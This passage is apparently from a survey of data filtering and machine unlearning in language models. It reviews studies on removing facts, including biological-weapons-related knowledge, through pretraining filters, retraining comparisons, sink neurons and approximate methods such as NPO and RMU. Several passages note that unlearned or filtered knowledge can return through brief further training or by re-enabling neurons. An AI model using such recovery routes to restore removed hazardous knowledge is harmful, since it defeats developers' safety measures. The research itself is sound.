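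When Oji and colleagues removed sentences that named both entities, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 14.2 points when they removed every sentence that named the subject. They think the first filter missed facts stated across more than one sentence. As evidence, they cite the facts that the models got wrong in English, which are unlikely to have transferred from English. Accuracy on these was still 30.1% after the first filter but fell to 24.4% after the second, about the same as for a model with no Persian training.

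That comparison supports the explanation that the search missed documents, but it does not rule out that other sentences helped the model indirectly. A Persian sentence about Einstein's years in New Jersey could help a model choose Princeton as his place of death, even if the sentence doesn't say where he died. Including the subject's name alone does not seem to help, though. When Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive replacements may have weakened what the model had learned in English, or lowered the quality of the training data.

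Some knowledge transferred from English. With no Persian sentences about the subjects, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right, compared with 24.4% of the facts it did not know in English. The model without Persian training had almost equal rates for the two groups, so the difference is unlikely to arise only because some facts are easier than others.

The amount of transfer depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, Persian accuracy was close to that of the model with no Persian training. For those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was 46% to 51%. This helps explain why facts about figures and places from the Persian-speaking world transferred poorly, since half of their subjects had fewer than about 300 English mentions.

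For a fact as common as Poland's capital, then, deleting every Persian page about Warsaw would probably leave a model with some ability to answer in Persian. But most facts did not transfer, so the number of English pages about a fact is a poor predictor of whether a model can answer in Persian. These results come from one pair of languages and one small model. Facts may transfer more between languages that share a script and many names, which would make it harder to remove a fact by filtering pages in only one language.

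### Removing a whole topic

Instead of finding every statement of a fact, developers can remove nearly everything on its subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with biology questions that experts consider related to the threat but harmless in themselves. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which takes roughly 1,900 times as much computation as training one of Sindlinger and colleagues' larger models.

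The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the topic. The strongest version deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which returned about half of them to the training data. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

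The filtered models did no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, without showing the models a list of options. On multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced accuracy, but the models still did better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their ability in unrelated subjects.

Part of the remaining multiple-choice score may not reflect knowledge of biology. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. They also trained filtered models on documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology, and this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling real writing on the subject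 helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, a document can improve a test score without teaching the model any of the tested facts.

A model might also have knowledge that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the topic. These models were much harder to reteach than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, which suggests that filtering had kept most of it out. The filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so they had not lost the ability to understand the subject.

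Topic-wide filtering worked here without any attempt to identify the documents behind each fact. The strongest filter was designed to remove too much, including many documents that probably stated none of the tested facts. It therefore removed both direct statements and indirect support, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The unfiltered model was also far from expert, answering about 50% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly, so filtering had less knowledge to prevent than it would in a leading model.

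The method depends on the topic having its own vocabulary. Detailed knowledge of virology appears mostly in documents full of technical terms, so a list of those terms can be used to find them. Warsaw, however, is mentioned in football reports, airline timetables and novels, and deleting every document that mentions it would remove much other knowledge about the city and the country.

*Knowledgeless Language Models (2026)* tests an extreme form of broad removal by replacing the names of people, places and events throughout the pretraining text with placeholders, then training models from scratch. A sentence about Warsaw could still teach such a model how people write about capitals, but the model could not connect what it learned to the name "Warsaw". Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that hiding entities suppresses the learning of facts. Because the approach prevents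 a model from learning about any named entity, it suits systems that take their facts from documents supplied with each question. These systems must also replace the names in every question with placeholders and restore them in the answer.

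## What deleting documents achieves, measured against a retrained model

Unlearning researchers judge success by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set, the documents to be removed. They start with a model already trained on those documents and try to adjust it to match the retrained model, using far less compute than retraining would take. If the retrained model would still reproduce a fact, a successfully unlearned model should reproduce it too.

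### The retraining standard

Retraining on the same data can produce different models, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common version. For every set R of possible models,

Pr(the retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the unlearned model is in R) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The tolerances ε and δ are small numbers. If both are zero, the two procedures produce any given kind of model equally often, so nobody could tell from a model which procedure it came from.

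Let R be the set of models that name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and suppose that 90% of retrained models do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the definition requires between about 88% and 92% of unlearned models to name Warsaw, so a method that left no model naming Warsaw would not meet it.

In the earlier example of ten documents that state a fact, deleting three lowers recall from 0.97 to 0.92. An unlearning method that caused exactly this drop would fully meet the retraining standard, but the model would still correctly answer more than nine out of ten questions about the fact.

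Triantafillou and colleagues describe cases where the right response to a deletion request is to leave the model almost unchanged. Their memorisation score is the probability that a model predicts an example correctly after training on all the data, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. This is a leave-one-out effect averaged over training runs. If every example in the forget set scores near zero and has little effect on other predictions, the original model already behaves like a retrained one.

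Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model, guarantees this for every example. A model trained this way already meets the standard for deleting any one document, within the tolerance, without any change to its parameters, though it may still contain every fact in the document. The guarantee is weaker for groups of documents. In the simplest version, the tolerance for k documents is kε, so an ε of 0.1 for one document becomes 5 for fifty. Since e^5 is about 148, the guarantee for fifty documents rules out very little.

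### Two proposals for clearer names

Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this goal "untraining", because it reverses the effect of training on particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. Unlearning is then measured against a model retrained without any of the training examples that express the concept. If the forget set already contains all of those examples, the two tasks are the same.

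Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want nearly the opposite vocabulary. They would keep "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Other methods would take their names from what they do:

- Suppression lowers the probability of chosen outputs. One example is negative preference optimisation (NPO).
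- Obfuscation disrupts the model's internal activations on chosen inputs, as a method called RMU does.
- Editing replaces one answer with another.
- Refusal training teaches the model to say that it doesn't know.
- Filters block outputs without changing the model.

The two papers agree that a retrained model may correctly answer questions about the deleted data, and that wrong answers to those questions do not prove that a method has removed the data's influence. They differ in how they treat the removal of a concept, as well as in terminology. Triantafillou and colleagues define removal by reference to a retrained model, while Yoon and colleagues treat it as a policy question because somebody has to decide where the concept ends. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also remove the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital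 of France.

For facts, it is unclear which documents the wider definition would require deleting. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to list every example of a concept, and that some general abilities may have no natural set of examples. The examples of a fact could be the documents that state it, but deleting only those would leave any that support it indirectly, such as the news item about the ministers.

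Triantafillou and colleagues, in illustrating their definition, assume that a model retrained without any examples of a concept gets those examples wrong. This may not hold for facts. More than half of the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues tried to filter out survived retraining, although their filter missed some sentences. The assumption would hold for a fact only if the deleted documents included a necessary set for it.

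Yoon and colleagues also propose that a developer who claims machine unlearning should name the reference model, explain how it was produced, and report how closely the unlearned model matches it, including on reworded and adversarial questions. The developer should also test whether a little further training brings the deleted information back more easily than it would in the reference model. If retraining costs too much, the developer can use a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on the forget set, but should state the substitute's limits. A developer who only blocks certain answers should promise only to block them.

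Triantafillou and colleagues ask researchers to state which of the two goals they are pursuing and to choose tests that fit it. For example, a membership inference attack tests whether a text was in a model's training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is some evidence of untraining but no evidence that the model has lost the concept, which it may have learned from other documents.

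### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

Deletion requests often rest on a claim over particular records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and publishers can object to the use of their articles, but neither claim obviously extends to everything others have written on the same subject. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a newspaper report on an earthquake in Japan that Wikipedia also describes. If the newspaper withdraws its report, the model should lose the report's wording and anything that only the report contained, but it can keep facts that also appear in Wikipedia.

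Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on five documents they wrote about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, each time in a different style, and each document also covers 12 professors who appear nowhere else. A model that unlearns one document should lose information about the 12 professors found only in that document and keep information about the 60 shared ones. Most methods could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to remove its unique information without also damaging the shared information.

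The same reasoning applies to tests of privacy. Jeung and colleagues point out that the deleted document would be more familiar than other unseen text even to a retrained model, because that model has learned the shared facts from other documents. They therefore compare how well a membership inference attack does on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, instead of requiring the attack to do no better than chance.

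Sometimes the retraining standard requires more than stopping a model from answering. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to remove them. The developer could make the model refuse every problem in that data. But if the solutions improved the model's general mathematical ability, and a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, the unlearned model should lack it too.

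The case for removing a fact is based on the harm the model could do with it, whichever documents the model learned it from. Someone whose home address appears on twenty websites gains little if a model behaves as though one of those sites had never existed. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if the model learned them from documents outside the forget set. In *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, the expected output on questions about the unlearned knowledge is therefore uninformative, such as random guesses on multiple-choice questions. A retrained model that had learned the same facts from other documents would fail this test.

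Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often sufficient when disclosure is the only concern. But a model may stop answering one kind of question and still answer another. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that existing tests can substantially overestimate forgetting for this reason. With a wider range of questions, every method tested appeared to cause less forgetting.

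Several benchmarks mix the two goals. According to Yoon and colleagues, MUSE compares unlearned models with a retrained one when it tests for privacy leaks, but its knowledge test simply treats less overlap with the right answers as better. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, use no retrained model, so they can show that a model has stopped giving answers but not that it matches one trained without the data.

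### Giving each article its own neurons

Most unlearning methods try to isolate a document's influence after training has mixed it with everything else. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes a way to keep each document's influence partly separate from the start. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source.

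The method changes the neurons (intermediate values that the model computes from its input) in certain layers. In each of these layers, 500 shared neurons are active for every article, and each article also uses 100 of 8,000 others, called sink neurons. A random number generator picks these 100 using the article's title as its starting value, so the same title always gives the same neurons. Two articles share only one or two sink neurons on average.

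Suppose only one article gives the year a village was founded. Each time the model trains on this article, both the shared neurons and the article's sink neurons move towards predicting that year. Training on other articles constantly disturbs the shared neurons, but each sink neuron is active for only about one article in 80, so the sink neurons learn the year first. Once the model predicts the year confidently, the gradient becomes very small, and what the shared neurons had learned about it fades. When a fact appears in many articles, training keeps reinforcing it in the shared neurons, so they retain it.

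To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its sink neurons. In the experiments, the researchers activated those of the most similar other article instead. They compared this with retraining the model without the article. They measured knowledge by the truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length, and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

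| Kind of fact | Where it appears | Model retrained without the article | Original model with the article's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only in the article | Ratio below 1, by definition | Ratio falls sharply |
| Inferred | Only in the article | Ratio above 1, by definition | Knowledge remains |
| Shared | In several articles | Knowledge remains | Knowledge remains |

The researchers used the retrained model's own answers to separate unique facts from inferred ones, so its results for these two groups follow from how the groups were defined. They found that switching off an article's neurons had similar effects to retraining in all three groups. They also tested 200 facts that appeared in several articles and 200 that appeared in only one. Switching off the neurons barely changed the ratios for facts in several articles, but most of the ratios for facts in only one article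 fell towards zero.

Other articles may state some of the "inferred" facts in words that the researchers' software did not match. If so, the retrained model learned those facts directly. This does not weaken the comparison with retraining, but it makes the size of the inferred group a poor measure of how much models can infer.

Two common methods, NPO and gradient ascent, did worse at separating an article from the rest. Gradient ascent adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. The researchers applied each method for up to five passes through the target article, and both reduced knowledge of similar articles about as fast as knowledge of the target.

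The separation did not appear to make the model less capable. The model averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. Giving each article more sink neurons helped the model memorise more. In experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average truth ratio for facts found in one article rose from about 1 with 50 sink neurons per article to about 5.8 with 250, and switching the neurons off remained about as effective.

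The main drawback is that developers must decide before training what counts as a source. A copyright claim might require treating each publisher as one source, while a privacy request might concern a single page. The researchers say that handling requests that do not match the original sources is an open problem. They also have not tested models with much more than 1 billion parameters, or how further training of the finished model affects the separation.

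A widely repeated fact would be especially hard to remove. Thousands of articles support the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so the shared neurons should learn it. Switching off the sink neurons for all those articles would probably leave the fact in place, even if a model retrained without the articles would not know it. To remove it, the developer would have had to group all the relevant articles as one source before training.

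The researchers tested such a group by adding the seven Harry Potter books, as a single source, to web text from C4. With the books' neurons turned off, the model matched one trained only on the web text, both in answering questions about the books and in how quickly it relearned them from excerpts. Further training undid the unlearning from NPO within ten steps. The comparison model could still have learned about Harry Potter from the web text, so matching it did not require removing all knowledge of the subject.

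Switching off neurons also leaves the information in the parameters, so someone with a copy of the model could recover it by switching the neurons back on. The developer can delete the information permanently by setting the parameters connected to an article's sink neurons to zero, but other articles use the same neurons. With 100 neurons per article from a pool of 8,000, deleting 55 articles this way would disable about half the pool.

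### What TOFU's reference model knows about people it never saw

TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, tries to avoid the problem of shared facts by using invented people. It has 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, all written by GPT-4. In the largest version of the test, the forget set covers 20 authors, or 400 questions. According to *Revisiting the Past* (2025), researchers make the reference model by fine-tuning an existing model on only the other authors, rather than retraining from scratch.

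Since the authors are fictional, the reference model should know nothing about the 20 it never trained on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*. They had GPT-4o compare each response with the right answer and judge whether the response revealed specific information that the model could not plausibly have guessed from the question. GPT-4o judged that the reference model's responses did so for 95 of the 400 questions (23.75%).

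They also tested indirect questions, which leave out the author's name and other identifying details. One asks what the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books does for a living. The reference model revealed information 3.6% of the time on these questions. The table compares the reference model with the model trained on all 200 authors and with three unlearning methods. DPO here means training the model to prefer refusals to the original answers.

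| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Reference model | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| After NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| After DPO | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| After RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

Kim and colleagues think the reference model learned patterns that the authors share. Their examples suggest that many of its right answers were easy to guess. When asked how Baku had inspired one author, it mentioned the city's rich history and culture, as the answer key did. It also correctly said that another author's books had not been adapted for the screen, and that a writer of "Love Inspired" fiction had also tried historical fiction. The last answer is more specific, but historical fiction is still a likely guess for a second genre.

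Patterns in GPT-4's text probably made guessing easier. When Jeung and colleagues first used it to invent professors, it gave 2010 as the graduation year for nearly 40% of them and made too many of them Canadian. They revised their instructions four times to get more variety. TOFU's fictional authors are a different set, but a model fine-tuned on 180 of them could learn similar patterns and use them to guess facts about the other 20. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) also warns that information leaking through GPT-4's text may make TOFU's reference model an imperfect standard.

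Shared style and common answers therefore seem a better explanation than inference about particular people. The reference model had no other documents about the 20 missing authors from which to infer facts about them, unlike a model trained on thousands of pages about Warsaw. It could still use clues in the question, such as a name that suggests a nationality. The lower score on indirect questions doesn't show how much these clues helped, because the score of the model trained on all the authors fell by a similar proportion. Comparing the reference model's responses with the correct answers to similar questions about other authors would help test this. If the responses matched those answers about as often as they matched the correct answers for the missing authors, common answers would explain most of the apparent knowledge.

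On direct questions, all three unlearning methods reveal less than the reference model, which never saw the authors. A developer who wants to prevent disclosure would welcome this, but it overshoots the retraining standard, which is to match the reference model. RMU also fails that standard on indirect questions, where it reveals about four times as much as the reference model and nearly as much as the model before unlearning.

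Other comparisons confirm that these methods do not reproduce the reference model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues measured the average per-token probability that the reference model assigned to the start of responses to direct questions. It was 0.86 for the reference model's own responses, 0.05 for NPO's and 0.0001 for RMU's. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain gaps this large. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) measured the probabilities that other models assigned to one reference model's responses. Reference models trained with different random seeds assigned fairly similar probabilities, while unlearned models assigned much lower ones overall.

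## Unlearning experiments with incomplete forget sets and with attribution

Most unlearning methods do not search the training data. The developer supplies a forget set, and the method adjusts the trained model until it predicts those examples badly. The forget set may lack most of the documents behind a fact, or may even consist of questions and answers that never appeared in the training data. The method can still stop the model from giving the fact in some tests, but the model may still give it in others and may lose knowledge that the developer did not intend to remove.

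### How approximate unlearning works

A typical method trains the finished model a little further on two losses at once:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss, weighted by α, is usually the ordinary training loss on a retain set, a sample of material the model should keep. In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. It has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing an answer's probability towards zero until the model produces nonsense.

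NPO weakens its push as it succeeds. Let r be the natural logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The forget loss is

−(2/β) ln σ(−βr), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to r is 2σ(βr). At the start r is zero and the slope is 1, the same as in gradient ascent, but the slope shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. RMU instead pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random vector.

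All of these methods can affect text outside the forget set. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, estimate how one step of gradient ascent affects any other text by taking the product of gradients used for an ordinary training step and reversing its sign. (A different Kim and colleagues tested TOFU's reference model.) If a page about Paris helped a model name Warsaw as Poland's capital because the two gradients overlap, unlearning that fact can make the model worse at naming Paris as France's capital.

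### Attribution with a forget set that somebody has supplied

Attribution could help a developer choose the forget set, decide how strongly to unlearn each example in it, or predict how a retrained model would answer.

In a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues found that deleting the examples ranked highest by an influence function did more damage than deleting those that state the facts. They retrained the model after deleting the examples, so the test does not show whether the same examples would make a good forget set for approximate unlearning. GUARD, Attribute-to-Delete and DareU all use attribution to unlearn, but each starts from a supplied forget set.

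Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use attribution to weight the examples. They score each one by multiplying its gradient by the average gradient of the retain set. A high score means that unlearning the example is likely to harm retained knowledge. The weight of example i is

n · exp(−aᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(−aⱼ/τ) over the forget set),

where aᵢ is its score, n is the number of examples and τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 0.03, the value that Niu and colleagues used, two examples with scores of 0 and 0.03 get weights of about 1.46 and 0.54. If every example has the same score, all the weights are 1 and the method changes nothing.

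They tested GUARD on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, by unlearning 10% of the data from a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, here the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. NPO alone lowered the score on the forget set from 98.5% to 35.2%, and on the retain set from 98.6% to 78.5%. With GUARD added, the scores were 33.8% on the forget set and 89.3% on the retain set. Gradient ascent alone left the model unable to answer almost anything, with a retain score of 0.2%, and adding GUARD raised that score only to 22.4%.

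Niu and colleagues also derive a condition under which GUARD should lose no more retained knowledge than gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting. The condition held in only 28% of their checks on TOFU, but GUARD still improved retention there. The derivation covers a single training step, while the experiments used many.

GUARD's scores do not show where the model learned a fact, and they may lead the method to unlearn widely supported facts less. If the retain set contains many pages about Poland, the gradient for "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" will probably overlap with the gradients for those pages, and GUARD will give that example less weight. A model retrained without the forget set would probably keep the fact too, so the low weight is appropriate if the goal is to match retraining, but not if the goal is to remove the fact.

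Attribute-to-Delete, which Georgiev and colleagues published in 2024, uses attribution to predict the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set. It estimates how much each training example contributes to an output, subtracts the forget set's contributions, and fine-tunes the model to match the result. Georgiev and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, not language models.

Subtracting each document's estimated contribution may give a wrong prediction when several documents repeat a fact. In the earlier example of ten documents, adding up the leave-one-out effects predicts that removing all ten lowers recall by 0.12, but the true drop is 0.97. Contributions estimated from models trained on random halves of the documents would predict a drop of about 0.69, because many of those models would have been trained on only a few of the ten. This is closer, but a model adjusted to match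 the prediction would still answer more than a quarter of the questions correctly.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution as a reward. Its method, DareU, assumes that several data owners contributed to a model's fine-tuning data and that some now want their data removed. A small classifier learns to predict which owner's data a response comes from, and the probability it gives an owner is the attribution score for that owner. The language model then answers questions from the forget set, and reinforcement learning rewards it for responses with low scores for the owners who want their data removed.

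Lu and colleagues argue that raising the loss on every forget example is the wrong goal, because a retrained model still predicts some of those examples well from the remaining data. Raising the loss can also reward gibberish. One TOFU question asks which book by an invented author best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model's correct answer scored 0.9998 on DareU's classifier. A retrained model produced an invented title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", which scored 0.006, and a collapsed model that repeated the word "keen" scored 0.28. DareU favours lower scores, so it would prefer the invented title, whereas minimising the probability of the response would favour the gibberish.

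The table gives ROUGE-L scores for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two tests. One test used TOFU. The other used abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject categories, and the model had to unlearn one category. An unlearned model's score is better the closer it is to the retrained model's.

| Model | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | Abstracts, forget set | Abstracts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
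| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.895 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.172 | 0.908 |
| After NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.522 | 0.642 |
| After DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.456 | 0.704 |

DareU came close to the retrained model on TOFU's forget set but not on the abstracts. It took 39% as long as retraining for TOFU and 20% as long for the abstracts, but retraining meant repeating only the fine-tuning in both cases, which takes far less time than pretraining.

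The classifier predicts which owner's data a response resembles, without using the language model's parameters. This works best when the owners' data differ clearly, as with invented authors. If two owners' data both state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the answer "Warsaw" does not distinguish them. The model might also lower its score by changing its wording while keeping the fact.

### Frequent facts and how they survive

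A supplied forget set usually contains each fact once or a few times, however often it appears in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often are harder to unlearn. They trained small models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one-sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They also trained the models on questions about half of the people, which taught the models to answer questions about the rest.

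The researchers then unlearned one detail at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers that the models had not trained on. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the ROUGE-L score on these questions below 20% for both frequent and infrequent biographies. When the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence from a biography, it scored about 20 percentage points higher on frequent biographies than on infrequent ones. After refusal training, the model could still complete more than 98% of the biographies in both groups, so it had learned to refuse questions without losing the facts.

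The gap between the two tests grew with model size, as larger models became worse at answering the target questions but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies. A developer who tested a large model only on the questions would overestimate how much it had forgotten.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often a fact's two entities appear within 200 tokens of each other, then divided the facts into three frequency bands. The table gives the median count in each band.

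| Kind of fact | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |

The researchers unlearned either the low or the high band and used the middle band as the retain set. For the same loss of general ability, facts in the high band were harder to unlearn. In some runs, the model got much worse at answering reworded questions about them. But when it was shown a question with its correct answer and asked whether the answer was true, it still scored 99% or above. Scores on both tests fell further for the low band. Unlearning the forget set for capitals might therefore remove the link between Aruba and Oranjestad, which appear together about 44,000 times, more easily than the link between China and Beijing, which appear together 28 million times.

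The target answers in the true-or-false test are all correct, so a model that tends to say "True" to everything would score well without knowing any of the facts. This tendency cannot fully explain the scores, because it would not by itself produce lower scores for rarer facts.

The bands are also relative to each kind of fact, so the results do not give a count above which unlearning fails. Oranjestad is in the low band for capitals, but its count is about twice the median for high-band books. Famous facts also differ from obscure ones in ways other than frequency. The invented biographies avoid that problem, but the frequent ones also appeared in more varied wording. Hubble's planted biographies could help separate the effects of repetition and wording, because its researchers trained some models on exact copies and others on paraphrases.

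### When the forget set does not match what the model knows

Someone who asks for personal information to be removed may not know which details the model has learned, so the request may leave out some that the model knows and include others it doesn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues call the first problem under-unlearning and the second out-of-knowledge unlearning. They tested both on 20 of TOFU's invented authors, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ten facts about each of these authors and all 20 about each of the other 180.

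In the test of under-unlearning, the forget set contained only five of the ten learned facts about each author. In the test of out-of-knowledge unlearning, it also contained five facts that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 48 steps of gradient ascent, when the two versions had forgotten the requested facts by similar amounts.

| Forget set | Learned facts in the request | Learned facts left out | Facts about other authors |
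|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Five learned facts per author | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| The same, plus five facts never learned | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.435 |

The facts left out of the request became less likely, but only about as much as facts about other authors, so Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to general damage to the model. Unlearning five facts about a person did not specifically affect the other five. Similarly, a request that omits someone's address would probably leave the address in the model, even if it covered many other facts about that person.

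Adding facts the model had never learned to the forget set did much more damage to the knowledge it should have kept. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients for these facts overlapped far more with the retain set's gradients. Gradient saturation probably contributes. The facts the model knows best start with small gradients, so unknown facts may dominate the first updates.

The size of the extra damage depends on the measure. The model became less confident in correct answers about other authors (the probability it gave them fell to 0.435 instead of 0.669), but the answers it generated were not much worse (their ROUGE-L score was 0.628 instead of 0.649).

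To avoid both kinds of mismatch, Kim and colleagues collect facts from the model's own responses. Their method, CONFS, prompts the model with a person's name, and GPT-4o splits the responses into single facts. CONFS then prompts the model with follow-up questions, such as when a book mentioned in a response was published. It turns the results into questions and answers, and discards any answers that the model does not give consistently.

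The table compares CONFS with two other ways of asking the model for a forget set on TOFU. RWKU-style prompting follows the procedure of RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. The loss on the retain set was 0.45 before unlearning.

| How the researchers built the forget set | Share of facts outside TOFU's own forget set | Increase in loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 |
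| RWKU-style prompting | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

CONFS did the least damage, but more than half of its facts were outside the set the researchers had trained the model on. Kim and colleagues deliberately include false statements that the model repeats consistently, because users will see those too. They also say that the method does not identify which document the model learned a fact from, so it suits a request to stop a disclosure better than a request to withdraw an article.

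Removing words from the documents in a forget set weakens unlearning less than leaving out facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, masked 30% of the tokens in every document of a forget set about biosecurity, or had a language model rewrite the documents. Before unlearning, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 63.9% of the test questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy was 32.3% for the original forget set, 33.8% for the masked one and 31.4% for the rewritten one. At least 93% of the questions the model got wrong were the same whichever version the researchers used. Masking noticeably weakened unlearning only when it covered more than about 30% of the tokens.

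Wang and colleagues suggest that unlearning depends on a few important terms, most of which remained after masking and rewriting. Using only those terms as the forget set worked about as well as using the full documents. But every document was still represented, so the experiment did not test forget sets that lack whole documents. Together with the results on invented authors, it suggests that a forget set needs to cover the facts in the training data but need not repeat the wording.

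### Facts that share a passage

Unlearning can fail even when the forget set contains exactly the right facts, because of how the training text combined them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts arranged in different ways. One version gave each fact its own short text, while another combined several facts in a paragraph, such as a man's birthplace, his job as an airline pilot, his marriage and his children's names. The researchers then tried to unlearn one or a few facts from each paragraph.

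They used gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. They varied the strength of each method and plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived against how much target knowledge disappeared. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, and higher if the method removes more of the target knowledge.

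When each fact had its own text, the area was generally around 0.6 or higher. When facts shared a paragraph, it was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, so the methods removed the other facts about as fast as the targets. Putting each fact in a separate sentence within the paragraph helped substantially, as did unlearning everything in a paragraph together. Wu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts with overlapping wording in closely related ways, which makes them hard to separate later.

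The effect of paraphrases depended on which facts they covered. Paraphrasing only the target facts, with three versions of each, made unlearning harder, which agrees with Krishnan and colleagues' results for frequent biographies. Paraphrasing only the retained facts made unlearning easier, because the model remembered those facts better. Paraphrasing all the facts also improved the balance between forgetting and retention, so a developer could make later unlearning easier by paraphrasing the whole fine-tuning set.

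Wu and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned on data in which the same few facts always appeared together. During pretraining, a widely known fact appears alongside many different facts. One page may say that Warsaw is a capital and give its population, while another says that it is a capital and lists its football clubs. This variety might make the fact easier to separate from any one of the others, but the number of mentions makes it harder to remove. Researchers would need to pretrain models on controlled text to find out which effect is stronger.

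### Writing a forget set instead of tracing one

Developers can have a language model write the forget set for a whole subject. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated textbooks from only the subject's name in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into ten parts and wrote 20 points about each part for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It then wrote five short chapters on each of the 800 points. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

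They compared these textbooks with forget sets chosen by experts, lists of facts that the same model wrote from a keyword, and real documents that the model selected from two pretraining corpora. Their measure of success is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the target subject minus half the average percentage drop on three general tests. The averages below cover two models and three unlearning methods.

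| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by experts | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
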